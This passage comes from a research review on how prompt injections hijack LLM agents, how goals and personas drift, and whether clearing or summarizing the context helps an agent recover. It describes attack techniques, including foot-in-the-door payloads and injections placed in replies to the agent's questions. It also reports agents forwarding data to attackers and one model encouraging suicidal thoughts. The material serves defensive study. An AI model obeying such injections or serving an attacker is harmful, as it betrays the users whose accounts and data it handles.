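| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
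| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Yes | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | No | Often |

### Continuing from their own messages

Models may recognize and favor their own text, so Menon and colleagues suspected that an agent's own record might influence it more than another model's would. In the goal-reversal test, each model spent 15 steps maximizing profits. The experimenters then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change. The model continued for ten more steps with its earlier messages still in context.

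The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. In one run, the standard Claude ranked the stocks by growth and put its whole budget into the top two. The thinking version usually switched. In one run, it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks.

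Of all these tests, this one comes closest to deleting the payload and keeping the hijacked steps. A contrary instruction had replaced the one to maximize profits, and the model had written the record itself. The old goal still persisted in two of the seven newer models tested. The record may not have been the only cause, however, because the emails and articles in the second phase argued for profit, and the portfolio was still full of high-growth stocks. Menon and colleagues report no run in which the same models start with the emissions goal and an empty history under the same pressure, so there is no equivalent of $r_{00}$ to compare with. The models also didn't continue from another model's history, so the test can't show whether having written the history themselves made a difference.

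The agent's record in this test also contains no wrongdoing, since maximizing profits was its assigned task at the time. Continuing that work gives the agent no reason to think it did anything wrong, whereas rereading a message it sent to a stranger might.

### Following instructions and resisting drift

These differences may arise because some models give more weight to the system prompt than others. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from tools. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a system prompt that told it to maximize profits, followed immediately by a user message that told it to minimize emissions, with no other pressure.

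GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their strong results elsewhere. Among the other models, results on this test had little connection to results on the others. Qwen3-235B came next here but adopted the drift in inherited histories and failed to switch in the goal-reversal test. The Gemini models almost always obeyed the user's message over the system prompt, yet they switched reliably when the system prompt changed. A model's ability to rank conflicting instructions therefore doesn't predict how it will respond to a record of past actions. Similarly, refusing an injected prompt and stopping after a first hijacked step may be separate abilities.

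Menon and colleagues also built a simulation of an emergency room. The agent has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue, while reports of deaths and bad publicity push it to order patients by medical need instead. Drift is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one misordered pair gives a score of 0.25.

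Most models resisted the pressure here too, apart from the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inherited histories had much less effect than in stock trading. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after inheriting GPT-4o mini's run under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after inheriting GPT-4o mini's goal-switching run. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, and that the models' own values may also matter. Patients also leave the queue as doctors see them, which gradually removes the effects of earlier decisions, whereas a portfolio keeps those effects until the agent sells.

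### Naming the right goal without pursuing it

When the models took over after the 32-step first phase, most recognized that their job was now to maximize profits, and they put each new quarter's budget into fast-growing stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks GPT-4o mini had bought. Suppose a model inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks and correctly invests $10 million in each of the next ten quarters. If prices don't change, half the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks at the end, and the drift score is 0.5 even though every new purchase was right.

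Ambiguous instructions explain part of this. The original prompt told the agent to use all of its quarterly budget but didn't mention money already invested. When Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying the budget included holdings the agent could sell, GPT-5-mini went from incomplete to consistent adherence in the pressure takeover. Other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse.

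Imitation may explain some of the rest. After a long record of purchases with few sales, the agent might keep following that routine while aiming at a new goal. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because nobody had told it to sell. This was the model's own run, so this kind of failure doesn't require a record inherited from another model.

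Two differences might explain why these results seem to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking removed self-conditioning in a running-sum task. First, that task counted only new mistakes, and by that standard an agent that invests new money correctly but keeps its old holdings makes no mistakes. Reasoning could therefore keep new decisions correct without leading the agent to repair the effects of earlier ones. Second, Sinha and colleagues removed the reasoning from earlier turns, while the trading agents had to reason out loud, so GPT-4o mini's arguments for its choices stayed in its history.

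Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoid drift in the goal-reversal test and helped Gemini 2.5 Flash do so after the 16-step first phase. In the ordinary goal-switching test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted both with and without reasoning.

A hijacked agent's earlier actions can keep causing harm after the injected goal has stopped guiding its decisions. If an agent created a mail rule that copies every invoice to an attacker and then returned to its summaries, the attacker would keep receiving invoices until the agent noticed the rule and deleted it.

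### Persona drift and attention to the system prompt

Research on chatbots found a similar instability in manner and character before the studies of trading agents. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to answer in French and one to sound joyful. Each round, they asked one copy a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed that copy's prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 was steadier, but its score still fell by about 10 percent.

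The model also began to follow its partner's system prompt, although it had seen only the text its partner wrote under that prompt. A pattern of behavior can therefore spread through a context even if the instruction behind it doesn't appear there. That is one of the conditions for a hijacking to outlast its payload, although here the pattern came from the other speaker and not from the model's own replies.

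Li and colleagues proposed a cause they call attention decay. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The combined weight $\pi$ on the system prompt measures how much the model draws on it. If all tokens had equal weight, $\pi$ for a 100-token prompt would decline smoothly from 10 percent in a context of 1,000 tokens to 5 percent in one of 2,000. In the part of LLaMA2-7B that they examined, $\pi$ instead stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They offer a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own text stays close to the prompt in its internal geometry, while text from another speaker introduces new directions that compete with the prompt.

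If attention decay also explains drift in agents, tool results would weaken the influence of the user's request more than the agent's own steps do. They would also weaken the influence of the injected instructions, since later emails push those further back in the context too. So attention decay alone doesn't predict that an injected goal will strengthen.

The evidence that attention decay causes drift is indirect. Li and colleagues raised the prompt's weight from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and models then followed the prompt better. At $k = 0.5$, a weight of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. But extra attention to an instruction could help even if lost attention didn't cause the drift. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also worked, and worked better than reweighting in later rounds. Both remedies reduced the model's accuracy somewhat on a test of general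 knowledge. In the trading simulation's filler test, a long message had little effect on drift, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory. However, that message repeated a single token and may have drawn far less attention away from the prompt than varied text would.

### Models that invent a character for themselves

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, looked for a cause of drift in what models write about themselves. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal topics, such as regrets and friendship, and after every 12 topics gave them psychological questionnaires covering 40 traits and attitudes. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of the 40, compared with only 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version. Larger models in the Qwen and Mixtral families were also less stable than smaller ones, but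 the differences were smaller.

Small models often answered that they were AI systems with no personal history. Larger ones made up memories and feelings, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the models then treated these inventions as facts about themselves. This would be a kind of self-reinforcement, because a model's earlier text would change how it presents itself later. But Choi and colleagues inferred this from reading the conversations and did not test it by deleting the invented details. They also count any trait without a statistically significant change as stable, so a model that answers questionnaires erratically can look more stable than one that answers consistently.

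Assigning a character at the start did not reliably make traits more stable. For Llama 3.1 405B, the number of stable traits rose from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the type of character. For GPT-4o, it either fell from 5 to 2 or rose to 6.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift in the internal activations of three open-weight models. They recorded activations while the models played 275 roles and while they acted as ordinary assistants. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, which tracks how close a model is to its usual self. They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual position on the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from that position in conversations with emotionally distressed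 users or about the nature of AI.

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If so, persona drift does little to sustain itself and continues because the user keeps provoking it. However, Lu and colleagues didn't test this by editing the model's earlier replies, which also influence what the user says next.

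Persona drift can have serious consequences. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by capping the activations. Whenever the model's position $\langle h, v\rangle$ along the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, they move its activation $h$ back:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

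If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, capping adds $2v$, which returns the position to 5 when $v$ has length 1. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

The same method probably would not stop a hijacked agent. Forwarding an invoice is a short, practical task, the kind that kept these models close to their usual persona. An agent could serve an attacker while remaining as polite, methodical and helpful as ever.

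### Whether drift runs away, levels off or reverses

The restoring force that Dongre and colleagues reported would imply that drift levels off. They estimated it by fitting a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, to the divergence $D_t$ from the reference model. Rearranging this gives

$$D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)\,D_t,$$

so $1+b$ is the share of the current divergence that carries over to the next turn. A value above 1 would mean that drift feeds on itself, and a value between 0 and 1 that it gradually settles. Their estimates of $b$ give these carry-over factors:

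| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.44 |

For the first two models without reminders, almost no drift carries over from one turn to the next, as with random noise around a fixed average. This is evidence against drift reinforcing itself in this eight-turn writing task, but it doesn't show that anything pulls a drifting model back. The value of −1.44 for Llama 3.1 8B implies swings that grow from turn to turn, so its fitted line would never settle at the estimated equilibrium of 17.6.

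Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of simulated customer-service conversations. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent, and an AI judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases, drift resumed in later turns. In the writing task, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Reminders seem to help, though perhaps only for a while. None of these conversations contained an attacker's instruction competing with the reminders.

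A curve can also level off because of how the score is calculated. The cumulative score in the original trading study averages over all purchases so far. An agent that made only wrong purchases for ten steps and only right ones for the next ten, with equal budgets, would still score 0.5 against a perfect baseline, even though it had fully recovered.

Averages can also hide a split between runs. In the goal-reversal test, models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes a similar split in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection to how full the context window was. They show that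 a bad state can persist, though the agent may be confused rather than committed to another goal.

Most of this evidence suggests that drift does not grow steadily without limit. Many runs stay on course, others switch to a different pattern and keep to it, and some models reverse sharply once they notice the conflict. For an injected goal, the chance that an agent stops pursuing it in a given run would therefore be more informative than the average drift across many runs.

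### Gradual pressure and a sudden command

In most of these simulations the pressure continues until the end, as the attacker's messages did in Habdank's lunar habitat, so a trading agent that keeps buying the wrong stocks may be responding to the latest email each time. The main exception is the original goal-switching test without added pressure, in which drift grew with the number of earlier steps, but no longer did so once the context was empty. This is the best evidence here that a goal strengthens during a run, but it comes from older models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed little drift.

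Arike and colleagues found that appeals to the model's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands. An injected payload is more explicit than such appeals and can change an agent's behavior in a single step, so a model that resists 30 steps of persuasion might still follow it.

The two situations also differ in what the record contains at the start. When the trading agents had to switch goals, nearly all of their record served the old one. A hijacked agent's record usually contains several ordinary steps and only one that served the attacker, so imitating its past steps could return it to the user's work. This protection may be weak when the two goals are compatible. An agent can't buy a stock that has both the highest growth and the lowest emissions, but it can both summarize an invoice and forward it, and a record full of summaries contains no example of refusing to forward an invoice.

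Gradual drift is also harder to locate than a successful injection. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as the result of actions that each seem plausible at the time, which makes it hard for a supervisor to tell when the agent went wrong. With a successful injection, researchers can identify the first hijacked step and compare what the agent does before and after it.

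## What agents do after they first obey an injection

After its first hijacked step, an agent may serve the attacker until the run ends or return to the user's task. Pinjari and Saint-Germain labeled every step of the agent runs in their benchmark, AgentDrift. It contains 5,536 hijacked runs, which follow three patterns. In the table, B is a benign step, I is the step at which the agent reads the payload, and H is a hijacked step.

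| Pattern | Order of steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B … B, I, H … H | 3,136 |
| Partial hijack | B … B, I, one or two H, B … B | 1,500 |
| Delayed execution | B … B, I, B … B, one H, B … B | 900 |

In a partial hijack, the agent with the invoices would forward one or two of them, notice that something was wrong and go back to its summaries. In delayed execution, it would read the email, keep summarizing, forward a single invoice some steps later and then resume summarizing.

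Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the runs, including the tool results and the labels, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain set a quota for each pattern, so the last column doesn't show how often real agents behave in each way. Their instructions also specified the agent's thoughts. In a full hijack the agent had to believe the payload, and in a partial one it had to name what was wrong before returning to the task.

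The three patterns also leave out some plausible runs. An agent might alternate between benign and hijacked steps, summarizing each invoice and then forwarding it, or it might recover and later relapse. Runs last only 3 to 11 steps, so even a fully hijacked run has few steps in which obedience could become more frequent.

AgentDrift shows how monitoring could give a false impression of persistence. A simple statistical detector that used only surface features caught 88.0 percent of the full hijacks, 23.1 percent of the delayed executions and 8.2 percent of the partial hijacks. If the three patterns were equally common in real use, about three quarters of the hijackings it caught would have lasted to the end.

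### Agents that start an attack but don't finish it

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested live agents on copies of two websites, the code-hosting service GitLab and a forum like Reddit. They wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account. They combined each goal with two easy user tasks and two forms of injection, which gave 84 runs per agent. An AI judge decided whether the attacker had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

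In an earlier version of their paper, Evtimov and colleagues reported that the attacker diverted the agent in 17 to 86 percent of runs, depending on the model and its setup, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 percent. The final conference version also gives 86 percent as the highest rate of partial success and reports that agents often struggle to complete the attacker's goal.

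Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They argue that the agents kept trying to serve the attacker but couldn't operate the websites well enough. They labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often clicked on irrelevant things while its reasoning still referred to the attacker's goal. The agents were also poor at ordinary tasks. OpenAI's o1, the most successful at finishing attacks, completed 21 percent of a standard set of tasks on the same sites. It finished 14 of the 72 attacks it began, or 19 percent, which is about what one would expect from its general ability.

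Other figures suggest that agents also dropped the attacker's goal, or never fully took it up. In the same 84 runs, o1 completed the user's task 59 times, so at least 47 runs must have included both a diversion and a completed user task. In at least 33 of those, nearly half of all the diverted runs, o1 left the attacker's goal unfinished. However, the user tasks were deliberately easy, so o1 may have tried the attacker's task, failed and then done the simpler one.

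In one form of injection, the instruction stayed on the page where the agent found it. In the other, it was still available after the agent followed a link, but the agent typically learned the attacker's real aim only then. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs, out of 42 for each form.

| Agent | What it kept from earlier steps | Instruction left behind: diverted, finished | Instruction still available: diverted, finished |
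|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 10, 0 | 26, 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Nothing | 12, 0 | 17, 2 |
| o1 | Up to three observations | 31, 10 | 41, 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its own text and ten screenshots | 11, 3 | 34, 0 |

The GPT-4o agents saw only the current page, its address and the user's request at each step. Once they left the page containing the injected instruction, their context held neither the instruction nor any record of obeying it, and they finished none of the 22 attacks they had begun. When the instruction stayed available, they finished 5 of 43. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they fit the explanation that an agent keeps serving the attacker because it keeps reading the instruction.

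The pattern reverses for o1 and Claude, which both did better when the instruction stated the goal at the outset, even though they had to remember it. In many of their other diversions, they may have followed a link without adopting the goal behind it, and Claude's screenshots may have cut off part of the instruction. The same model finished 32 percent of one kind of attack and 10 percent of the other, so its skill with websites can't fully explain the results.

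### Whether more capable agents finish what they start

If agents' incompetence was protecting users in 2025, that protection should fade as agents improve. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *INFUSE* by giving 19 models 40 long tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, which the agents carried out one command at a time. Across 26,220 attacked runs without defenses, an AI judge found that injections had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6 percent on average. A program that looked for concrete results, such as stolen files or changed credentials, found them in 15.4 percent. Explicit refusals were rare, at no more than 1 percent for any model.

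| Model | Compromised, according to the judge | Concrete result found | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |

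For the two weakest models, the judge's compromise rate is about twice the rate of concrete results. For GPT-5 the two rates are almost equal, which is consistent with a capable agent usually finishing an attack it has begun. The comparison is rough because the judge doesn't count every concrete result as a compromise. GPT-5.4 produced more concrete results than the judge counted as compromises, and a comparison with human raters showed that this judge tends to miss some compromises.

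More capable models weren't always easier to hijack. GPT-5.4 and the small GPT-5 Nano (8.4 percent) both had lower rates than GPT-5. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any of these. The rates also depend on the program around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, only 102 succeeded again. Some of that drop would occur in any repetition, because they had chosen attacks that worked the first time.

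GPT-5 failed to complete the user's task in only 5.7 percent of attacked runs, so it must have completed that task in at least 78 percent of its compromised runs. Nguyen and colleagues report that it often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task. An agent that treats the two goals as compatible has no reason to recover.

INFUSE also tests the constant-accuracy model's prediction that longer runs are compromised more often because they give an agent more chances to obey. Models with longer ordinary runs tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50, but within a single model the correlation was about zero. The within-model result counts against the idea that each extra step adds a similar risk. It doesn't show whether one hijacked step leads to another, because a run with one hijacked step counts the same as a run with ten.

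### Pursuing both goals in one run

GPT-5's behavior appears to be common. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) sorted runs by whether the agent pursued the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither. Their 728 scenarios cover office work, messaging, travel and banking. In each, they removed one necessary detail from the user's request, so the agent had to ask for it, and placed an injection in the reply. They compared this with placing the same injection in an ordinary tool result.

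| Model | Attack success, ordinary tool result | Attack success, reply to the agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.5 never carried out the attack after an ordinary tool result, but when the injection came in a reply, it did so in 1 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the setting. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was close to zero in both conditions.

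After a poisoned reply, many models most often pursued both the user's goal and the injected one, especially DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 and the Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 models more often kept to the user's task alone. An AI judge attributed much of the obedience to agents mistaking the injected instruction for part of the user's request. These proportions may not hold for ordinary injections, since an agent that has asked a question has good reason to expect instructions in the answer.

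*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined the order of events in 2,087 successful injections against four models. After working on the attacker's task, the agent returned to the user's task, rather than ending the run, in 68 percent of cases where its final message didn't mention the attack and 29 percent of cases where it did. The overall rate must lie between those figures, so a substantial share of hijacked agents went back to the user's work.

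An agent that returns to the user's task after obeying an injection hasn't necessarily recovered. The attacker goals in AgentDojo, the test environment that both this study and ASPI build on, are mostly short, one-off tasks such as sending a message or changing a password. Once the agent has changed the password, it has nothing left to do for the attacker, so its return to the user's task isn't a sign of resistance. Ending the run is also ambiguous, because the agent may have completed the user's task before it turned to the attacker's.

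Papers on attack methods also suggest that persistence has limits. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers need stronger or repeated instructions to keep control of an agent over a long run. That would be surprising if obeying an injection reliably made an agent more likely to obey again. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that agents complete the user's task less often as the injected dialogue gets longer, so the balance between the user's goal and the injected one depends partly on the payload.

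### Whether obeying once makes an agent obey again

*Breaking ReAct Agents* makes the most direct attempt to test, with real injections, how obeying one request affects whether an agent obeys the next. Its "foot-in-the-door" experiment added a harmless request, such as a simple calculation, to injections that asked for one harmful action. The injections' average success rate across four models rose from 41.9 to 76.4 percent, and their success rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 9.3 to 54.1 percent.

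Past obedience explains only part of this rise. The researchers separately varied where the harmless request appeared in the text and when the agent was told to carry it out. Placing it before the harmful request made an average difference of 13.1 percentage points, while having the agent carry it out first made a difference of only 4.6 points. Llama 3 was most likely to obey when the harmless request appeared first in the text but it was told to carry out the harmful one first. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from reading a harmless request first, which may make the whole message look more legitimate.

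Another comparison suggests a larger role for obedience. When the harmless request called for a tool that the agent didn't have, the attack's average success rate was 47.0 percent, only about 5 points above the ordinary attack. The agent couldn't do the harmless task, so it had no act of compliance to build on. But a request for a missing tool may also look suspicious, and the researchers excluded runs in which the agent tried to call the missing tool.

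They also kept the same injection but replaced the agent's first thought with one that planned only the harmless calculation. The attacks' average success rate rose from 81.8 to 93.0 percent, which suggests that a recorded intention to obey can add to the payload's effect. In a second set of attacks, aimed at stealing data, the same edit lowered the average from 80.2 to 76.2 percent. Only Llama 3.1's rate fell, from 91.5 to 65.0 percent, while the other three models' rates rose slightly. The edit therefore had no consistent effect across models and attacks.

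*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later studies that found similar effects when requests came from users rather than from injected text such as a stranger's email. In one experiment, seven persuasion techniques raised average compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3 to 51.3 percent, and the most effective was obtaining a small commitment first. Jailbreaks that escalate from innocent to harmful requests reached average success rates of 84 to 94 percent.

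Resisting once can also make an agent more likely to resist later. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, DeepSeek resisted a manager's order in 25 percent of cases after a first turn without pressure, and in 95 percent after it had resisted a manager once. Kimi, by contrast, corrected 62 percent of its rule violations after a neutral follow-up question, but only 20 percent when an employee had persuaded it to break the rule by appealing to costs.

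Both results fit the idea that agents become committed to what they have done, but other explanations are possible. In the cases where DeepSeek resisted strong pressure, it might have resisted anyway. Kimi still had the employee's argument in its context when it answered the follow-up question, just as a hijacked agent still has the payload.

### Inheriting a harmful task halfway through

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios, set in areas such as finance and medical communication, and ran each under three conditions. The agent received a legitimate task, a harmful request, or a history in which another model had already accepted the same harmful request. In the history, the other model had inspected the situation and written out the harmful tool call, but the call hadn't yet run. After this history, the agent received only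 the instruction "Continue".

In the four main model setups, agents did harm in 0 to 5 percent of the legitimate tasks and 40 to 95 percent of the inherited ones. The inherited rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the rates for the direct request. Each scenario ran once per setup and condition, so every 5 points of difference represents one scenario.

These rates are far higher than in the forged-history tests by Reflection AI and the UK AI Security Institute, where no model continued the harmful conduct in more than about 7 percent of cases. In the scenarios by Wu and colleagues, the history contained an explicit harmful request and a finished tool call that the agent only had to repeat. The word "Continue" may also have had much the same effect as the consistency sentence in *History Anchors*. The result supports the view that a record of earlier work makes an agent more likely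 to follow an instruction still in its context, but the record here contained only another model's preparations and no completed harmful act.

### Which comparisons are missing

None of these studies runs all four conditions of the experiment from the invoice example, in which a researcher keeps or deletes the payload and keeps or deletes the hijacked steps. The table shows the closest equivalents.

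| Study | Payload and record | Payload only | Record only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | o1 and Claude agents | GPT-4o agents, instruction still available | Missing | GPT-4o agents, instruction left behind |
| Nguyen and colleagues; Sehwag and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Ordinary attacked runs | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| *Breaking ReAct Agents* | Supplied harmless thought | Agent writes its own first thought | Missing | Missing |
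| Wu and colleagues | Inherited harmful task | Direct harmful request | Missing | Legitimate task, never attacked |
| *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* | Second turn after a violation under pressure | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Even the filled cells are only approximate. Evtimov and colleagues used different models with and without a record, so comparing their first two columns would confuse the effect of the record with the effect of the model. Legitimate tasks without an attack are a useful baseline, but they don't show what a hijacked agent does once the payload and the evidence that it obeyed are both gone.

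None of these studies has an entry in the record-only column. We therefore can't tell from them whether an agent that has forwarded one invoice to a stranger will forward the next one after the injected email disappears from its context.

These studies also don't vary the number of hijacked steps after a real injection, which a test for strengthening requires. *CoDeL* (2026), a paper on defending agents, provides part of the method. It uses an AI judge to compare an attacked run with a clean run of the same task and mark the first action that only the injection can explain. A researcher could count later hijacked steps from that point. The test also needs an attacker goal that the agent can act on repeatedly, such as forwarding every invoice rather than changing one password, and this requirement is harder to meet. Only repeated choices of that kind would show whether each act of obedience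 makes the next more likely.

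## Clearing, summarizing or restoring the context

Agent programs routinely cut old text from the transcript, usually because the context window is filling up. This might free a hijacked agent by removing the injected instruction, the record of obeying it, or both. It might also remove the user's own restrictions, or keep the injected instruction in a form the agent trusts more.

### How each intervention changes the transcript

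Suppose again that the agent reads the poisoned email at step 4 and forwards its first invoice at step 5, and that the user's request always stays in the context.

A *sliding window* shows the agent only its most recent steps. With a window of six, the email drops out just before step 11, and the forward from step 5 drops out one step later. But if the agent has forwarded more invoices in the meantime, the newer forwards are still in the window.

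*Periodic clearing* lets the history grow to a limit and then deletes nearly all of it at once. *Summarization* does the same but replaces the deleted text with a model-written summary. Returning to a *checkpoint* replaces the transcript with a copy saved before the attack. *Isolation* acts earlier than the others, using a separate model call to read the email and pass on only the values the main agent requested, such as the invoice's date and amount.

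| Intervention | The payload | The record of hijacked steps | Task information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Leaves as it ages | Old steps leave, recent ones stay | Everything older than the window |
| Periodic clearing | Leaves at the next clearing | Leaves too, except for the last step or few | Nearly the whole history, each time |
| Summarization | May survive in the summary | May survive in the summary | Whatever the summary omits or distorts |
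| Checkpoint | Gone, if the copy is old enough | Gone, if the copy is old enough | All work since the checkpoint |
| Isolation | Should never reach the main agent | Unaffected | Anything the main agent did not ask for |

### Conversational inertia

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared the first three interventions. They first examined the models' attention weights and found that each new reply's tokens gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies, a pattern that appears as diagonal lines on a chart of the weights. As the context grew, the share of attention on the model's own earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on user messages stayed about level. Wan and colleagues call the associated tendency to imitate earlier replies *conversational inertia*.

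Wan and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns can't show that imitation causes mistakes, so they also measured what happens when earlier replies are removed. They tested three models in eight text environments, including mazes, household chores, online shopping and several games. The sliding window held six rounds. For periodic clearing, which they call clipping, the history grew to 12 rounds and was then cut to one, so its average length was about the same as the window's. The summarizing agents followed the same schedule but also kept a list of summaries. The table gives average scores.

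| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Clipping | Clipping plus summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, clipping alone scored 14.5 points higher than keeping the full history, and clipping with summaries scored 14.4 points higher. The summaries therefore added nothing on average, and for the other two models they lowered the score. Wan and colleagues conclude that reduced inertia plays "a major role" in the benefit of summarizing. Despite these averages, GPT-4o mini did best with its full history in the household and shopping tasks, presumably because old observations were worth keeping there.

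Clipping also shortens the context and removes feedback from the environment, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the model's own replies. Wan and colleagues came closer to isolating this effect in a smaller experiment. They placed an agent at one position in a maze and gave it one of two four-step histories. In the good history it had moved straight to that position, and in the bad one it had shuttled right and left. After the bad history, agents with a sliding window scored 3.1 over 64 runs and agents with clipping scored 32.8.

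The planted moves left the six-round window within a few steps of a run that could last 60, but by then the agent had filled the window with similar moves of its own. The bad pattern outlasted the text that started it, apparently because the agent kept adding new examples to the window. Similarly, an agent that forwards an invoice every fifth step would always have at least one forward in a six-step window. This evidence comes from one maze and involves a pointless movement rather than a goal, but it suggests that a sliding window, which helped models with running sums, is poorly suited to stopping a repeated action.

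Clearing the context can remove information the agent needs. In another test, Wan and colleagues ran 50 household tasks 16 times each, with clipping at 12 rounds and with the six-round window. Success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on ten tasks, and clipping, which allows the longer memory, had the higher rate on nine of them. Some of these tasks required the agent to remember which places it had already searched.

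### Training on choices from short and long contexts

Wan and colleagues also tried to reduce inertia by training, using a method they call context preference learning. At a given point in a run, the model chooses one action based on its long history and another based on only the recent rounds. If the two differ, training favors the short-context action without checking which one works. The model then carries out the long-context action, so that later training examples include histories containing poor choices.

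The training uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favor one of two answers. It minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\text{short}}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\text{short}}\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\text{long}}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\text{long}}\mid c)}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the short context, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The value falls as $\pi_\theta$ shifts probability from the long-context action to the short-context one. The procedure used 8,000 pairs and changed 0.4 percent of the model's parameters.

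Training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. Deleting text helped more than training the model to resist it. Even for Qwen3-8B, training closed only about a third of the gap between the full history and clipping.

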